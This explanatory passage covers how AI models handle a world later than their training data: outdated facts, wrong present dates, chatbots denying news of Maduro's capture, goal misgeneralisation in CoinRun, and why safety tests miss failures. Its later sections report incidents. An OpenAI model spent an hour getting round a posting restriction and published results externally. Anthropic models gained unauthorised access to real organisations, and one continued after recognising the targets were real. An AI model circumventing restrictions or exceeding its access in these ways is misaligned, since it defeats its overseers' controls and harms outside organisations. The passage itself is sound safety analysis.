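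A model can forecast record heat well and still have this error, because the carbon dioxide concentration hardly changes over a few days and the observed starting state already reflects its past effects. Researchers could test for the error by training an AI model on the simulated past of a physics-based climate model and comparing its predictions with the simulated future, in which they can vary sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. This would test whether the AI model can extrapolate, but only against the physics-based simulation, which may itself respond to warming incorrectly.

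## Language models and agents in a later world than their training data

Language models are always used after their training data ends. A model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it, so its parameters reflect what people had written by a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists reported cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o, December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B and September 2024 for GPT-5. The shift is permanent because the world doesn't return to its state on that date, though a few individual facts may change back.

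The same gap affects behaviour. Developers also use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They judge whether an agent is safe by running tests before they release it.

### Missing facts, outdated facts and a wrong date

A model can fail on a question about the present for different reasons:

- A fact is missing if the training text never contained it, such as the result of a later election.
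- A fact is outdated if it was right when people wrote the text and has since changed, which is a concept shift.
- The present date is wrong if the model's answers treat some earlier date as today. It may then describe last year's election as a future event, even if everything it has stored about that election is correct.

A language model can give an outdated answer even when its training text contains the newer fact. Suppose 900 undated sentences name a company's former chief executive and 100 name the successor. A model that minimizes its average loss on these sentences will give the former executive a probability of 90%. If the sentences had dates, the model could learn that recent ones name the successor.

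*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or head coach. When asked who holds the post, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of cases. A model that knew neither name might do about the same. The researchers then kept only the cases where a model found the newer name reasonably probable when the question included a date, which left 28% to 66% of the records, depending on the model. In 4% to 10% of these, the model favoured the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one.

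Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. But the researchers had selected these cases because a dated question had already worked, and the cases make up only about 1% to 7% of all records. Most of the outdated preferences must have another explanation, such as the model never having learned the newer name well. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. This fits the counting example, since less text had accumulated about the new holders, but the study tested that explanation only indirectly.

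*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year models treat as the present by having them continue phrases such as "In 2019 there". A model's implied present is the first year for which "is" or "will" becomes more probable than "was". Across 13 models without instruction training, it was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. In a separate test that asked for the year directly, two models gave scattered answers before instruction training and answered 2023 afterwards, which was the most common year in the instruction data.

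Developers can put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In the study, this changed the models' stated year in 94.6% of 351 trials with different target years, but it changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state the right date and still write about last year as if it were in the future.

Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* compared models' accuracy on 2,226 facts with how often they claimed to know the answer, and found that some claimed to know less than they did and others claimed to know more. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave guidance based on less protective thresholds than the current ones, without indicating that its information might be out of date.

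### Measuring performance on later text

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Lazaridou and colleagues argued in *Mind the Gap* (2021) that researchers were not testing language models on text written after the training period, although people use them on such text. They pointed out that language data form a time series, so a model trained on the beginning of the series should be tested on its continuation. As with loans, a random split hides any loss of accuracy on later data.

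In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from 114 monthly collections of web pages, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the first month, then updated them month by month. They measured each version's perplexity on held-out pages from earlier months, its own month and later months, and compared it with that of a reference model trained from scratch on all the months. The table shows their results converted to percentages, with positive figures worse than the reference.

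| Way of updating | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new pages, half old, with smaller steps over time | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal shares from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Mixing in old pages prevented most of the forgetting. The half-and-half method roughly matched repeated retraining with 2.6 times less computation, although the comparison favours it because its final model had processed twice as many tokens as the reference model. Updating keeps a model current, but no method made much difference to how well it predicted text from later months (last column). That column averages over gaps of up to 11 years, so it overstates the loss in a model's first year.

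How much old text to keep depends on the subject. On current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, training on new pages alone gave about the same perplexity as the reference, while training on equal shares from every month gave a perplexity 13% higher. Much of the older text predated the library. On documentation for NumPy, a much older library, new pages alone gave a perplexity 7% above the reference, and equal shares gave one 4% above. Old text also helped with questions about mathematics, where earlier answers stay correct.

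The cutoff is also a gradual boundary. When Li and colleagues tested the models on names in Wikipedia articles, their performance for a given month often peaked years after they had trained on that month's pages. Li and colleagues suggest that models can learn these facts from later pages, so a model may know the last months before its cutoff less well than earlier periods.

Perplexity is an indirect measure of knowledge, because it also rises when page layouts or popular topics change. The researchers tried to measure the accuracy of answers instead, but the results were too noisy to be useful at this scale.

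### What search repairs

A chatbot with a search tool can find and use facts from after its cutoff without new parameters. Search supplies a missing fact only if the system decides to search, finds a reliable page and bases its answer on that page. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, all three succeed about 73% of the time. *LLMLagBench* notes that systems can fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. For example, a driver may ask for the legal alcohol limit without mentioning a date, but the law may have changed.

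On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had done so. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a service built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims came from misinformation. The critic Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes ChatGPT's explanation that "sensational headlines" could cause such confusion. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that when some users offered screenshots of the news as proof, chatbots called them fake.

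The training cutoff alone cannot explain the denials. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026) gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for the ChatGPT model and January 2025 for reliable knowledge in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither model was trained on data about the invasion of Venezuela. Claude still answered correctly by searching the web, and Google's Gemini also answered correctly, citing 15 sources.

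The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, and ChatGPT searched and gave the right answer. OpenAI, its developer, is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesman similarly said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. The case is well documented, but a few answers to one question are not enough to estimate how often such denials occur.

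A model that is wrong about the current date may be more likely to deny true reports of recent events. If a country's president had been captured before the model's cutoff, the training text would almost certainly mention it, so the lack of any mention is good evidence that it hadn't happened by then, but no evidence about whether it happened 15 months later. A model that treats its cutoff as the present will reject true reports for a reason that would have been sound at the cutoff.

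### Supplied text that contradicts the training data

Even when a search finds the right page, a model may give the older answer it learned in training. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models premises that contradicted what they had learned and asked questions that required combining those premises with other stored facts. The models often answered from stored facts alone. Simple fine-tuning did not reliably help, and it often damaged the stored knowledge.

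*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) told models to turn data into sentences, using only those data and keeping every value. When the data put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, one model wrote 1620, the true year. *MemoReason* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about real documents with their answers about fictitious versions. When the answer was a passage to extract and the fictitious version had changed it, all nine models did worse, six of them significantly. On questions that could not be answered from the document, models seemed readier to guess when the facts were real, but the difference was not statistically significant.

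The contradicting information in these experiments was false or invented, so they show that stored facts can override supplied ones, but not how often models reject true updates. A model that accepted everything it was given would also repeat hoaxes. A first report is not enough to tell an error from a real change, just as one unusual data point is not enough to tell an outlier from a level shift. Further reports help if they come from independent sources, and a correct present date helps because it shows how much time things have had to change.

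### Competence without the intended aim

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it does not change the goal an agent has learned. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

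*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random after training, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

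During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the data fit both aims equally well, just as records up to 35°C fit both demand curves equally well. To find out which aim the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent kept moving right and ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The part of the system that estimates future reward had instead learned to give the highest values to positions beside the wall.

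Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer cared about the shape rather than the colour, and the reward did not specify which mattered.

The formal definition separates a wrong aim from plain incompetence. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions. The researchers compare two explanations of it:

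p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

p_agt averages over the possible rewards R an agent could pursue, and p_dev averages over fixed rules d that have no goal, with η as the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a program heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 7% for a program that had memorised a route and got stuck. The researchers concede that these sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments.

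More varied training made the agent go for the coin far more reliably, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also pursued the coin when it kept learning on the changed levels without any reward information. This last method needs access to the changed levels, while the first two need a designer who knows in advance that the coin's position matters.

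With language models, it is harder to tell whether an unwanted action is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that ignores a restriction in order to finish a task may have learned the wrong aim from a correct reward, or its developer may have rewarded finishing the task regardless of the restriction. An outsider who sees only the action cannot tell which happened. Langosco and colleagues classify rewarding the wrong behaviour as reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralisation, because the agent scores well on the reward it was trained on.

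### Passed safety tests as a training baseline

Safety test results, like other test scores, are part of an agent's training baseline. To infer from them that an agent is safe in use, a developer needs these premises:

- The tests cover the task lengths, tools and access that the agent will have.
- The tests register a failure when one occurs.
- The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.
- There are enough tests to reveal any failure rate that would matter.

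An agent that passes short tests may still fail often on longer tasks. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate per test is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each test took 20 steps and every step carries the same small risk, the risk per step is below about 0.015%. The failure rate on a 2,000-step task could then still be as high as about 26%. It could be higher if the risk grows as a task goes on, and repeating a ten-minute test will never reveal a failure that takes an hour to develop.

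An agent's earlier test results become less informative when it gains new tools or wider access. An agent tested without an email account cannot send a harmful email, so the tests don't show whether it would send one if it had an account. Agents can also combine tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so testing each tool alone covers a smaller share of what the agent can do as tools are added. Wider access can also make the same mistake more harmful. Deleting the wrong file does no damage in a test copy, but it can in a live system. A test suite that counts failures without weighing their consequences does not measure this difference.

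### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post results only internally, but it spent an hour getting past the restriction that should have kept it from posting elsewhere, then published them outside the company.

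The second premise also failed. Many controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, so the risk per step is probably not constant.

OpenAI attributes the missed failures largely to a mismatch between its tests and actual use, especially in task length. This resembles a distribution shift, although the model had changed as well as its tasks. Developers who built a test suite around the failures of models that gave up early had little reason to test what happens when a model keeps working. If later models also work for long periods, the change is permanent, and the old suite's results will stay out of date.

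OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. OpenAI made these assessments itself, the sample was small, and some replays did not reproduce the original behaviour.

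### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was mistaken about the test environment itself. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of the company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

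Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised this and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Here, a model's mistake about the current date affected what it did as well as what it said, and every model used after its training cutoff will encounter dates later than its training data.

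Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (the harness is the software and setup around a model). It does not blame a distribution shift. The models had been given a false description of their surroundings and did their assigned task on that basis, and correcting the setup removes that cause. But the setup cannot fully explain why one model continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic says this model assumed they were part of the exercise, and it considers the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "short of ideal behavior" whatever Mythos 5 believed. It also cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

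The incidents also undermine the third premise. Realistic tests look like actual use, so a model cannot reliably tell them apart by their appearance. If it learns that targets in such tests are always simulated, it may treat real targets as simulated too.

### Broader training and staged deployment

Broader training narrows the gap if it varies the feature that will later change. The CoinRun agent trained on a great variety of levels, but this did not help until the coin was placed randomly in 2% of them. For agents, this means training and testing with longer tasks, more combinations of tools and conflicting instructions. OpenAI reports that improving its models on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that the tests measured something relevant, though they were built only after the failures had occurred.

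Staged deployment gives a new system to a few users first and expands access only if it behaves well. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause. The main advantage is that the early cases come from actual use rather than a designer's guess. This advantage lasts only while later use resembles early use. If the first users are careful employees with short tasks, opening the system to the public is another shift, and so is adding a new tool.

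A small first stage can also miss rare failures. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 reached a real organisation. At that rate, a stage of 1,000 sessions would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one such failure, while a million sessions would contain about 43. The risk in ordinary use may be very different, since the models in these evaluations were asked to attack systems and ran without the safeguards of the public versions.

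Someone also has to notice the failures that occur. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not begin its review until 23 July, and the two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions themselves. A staged release would have the same delay of about three months if its developer examined the records only afterwards.
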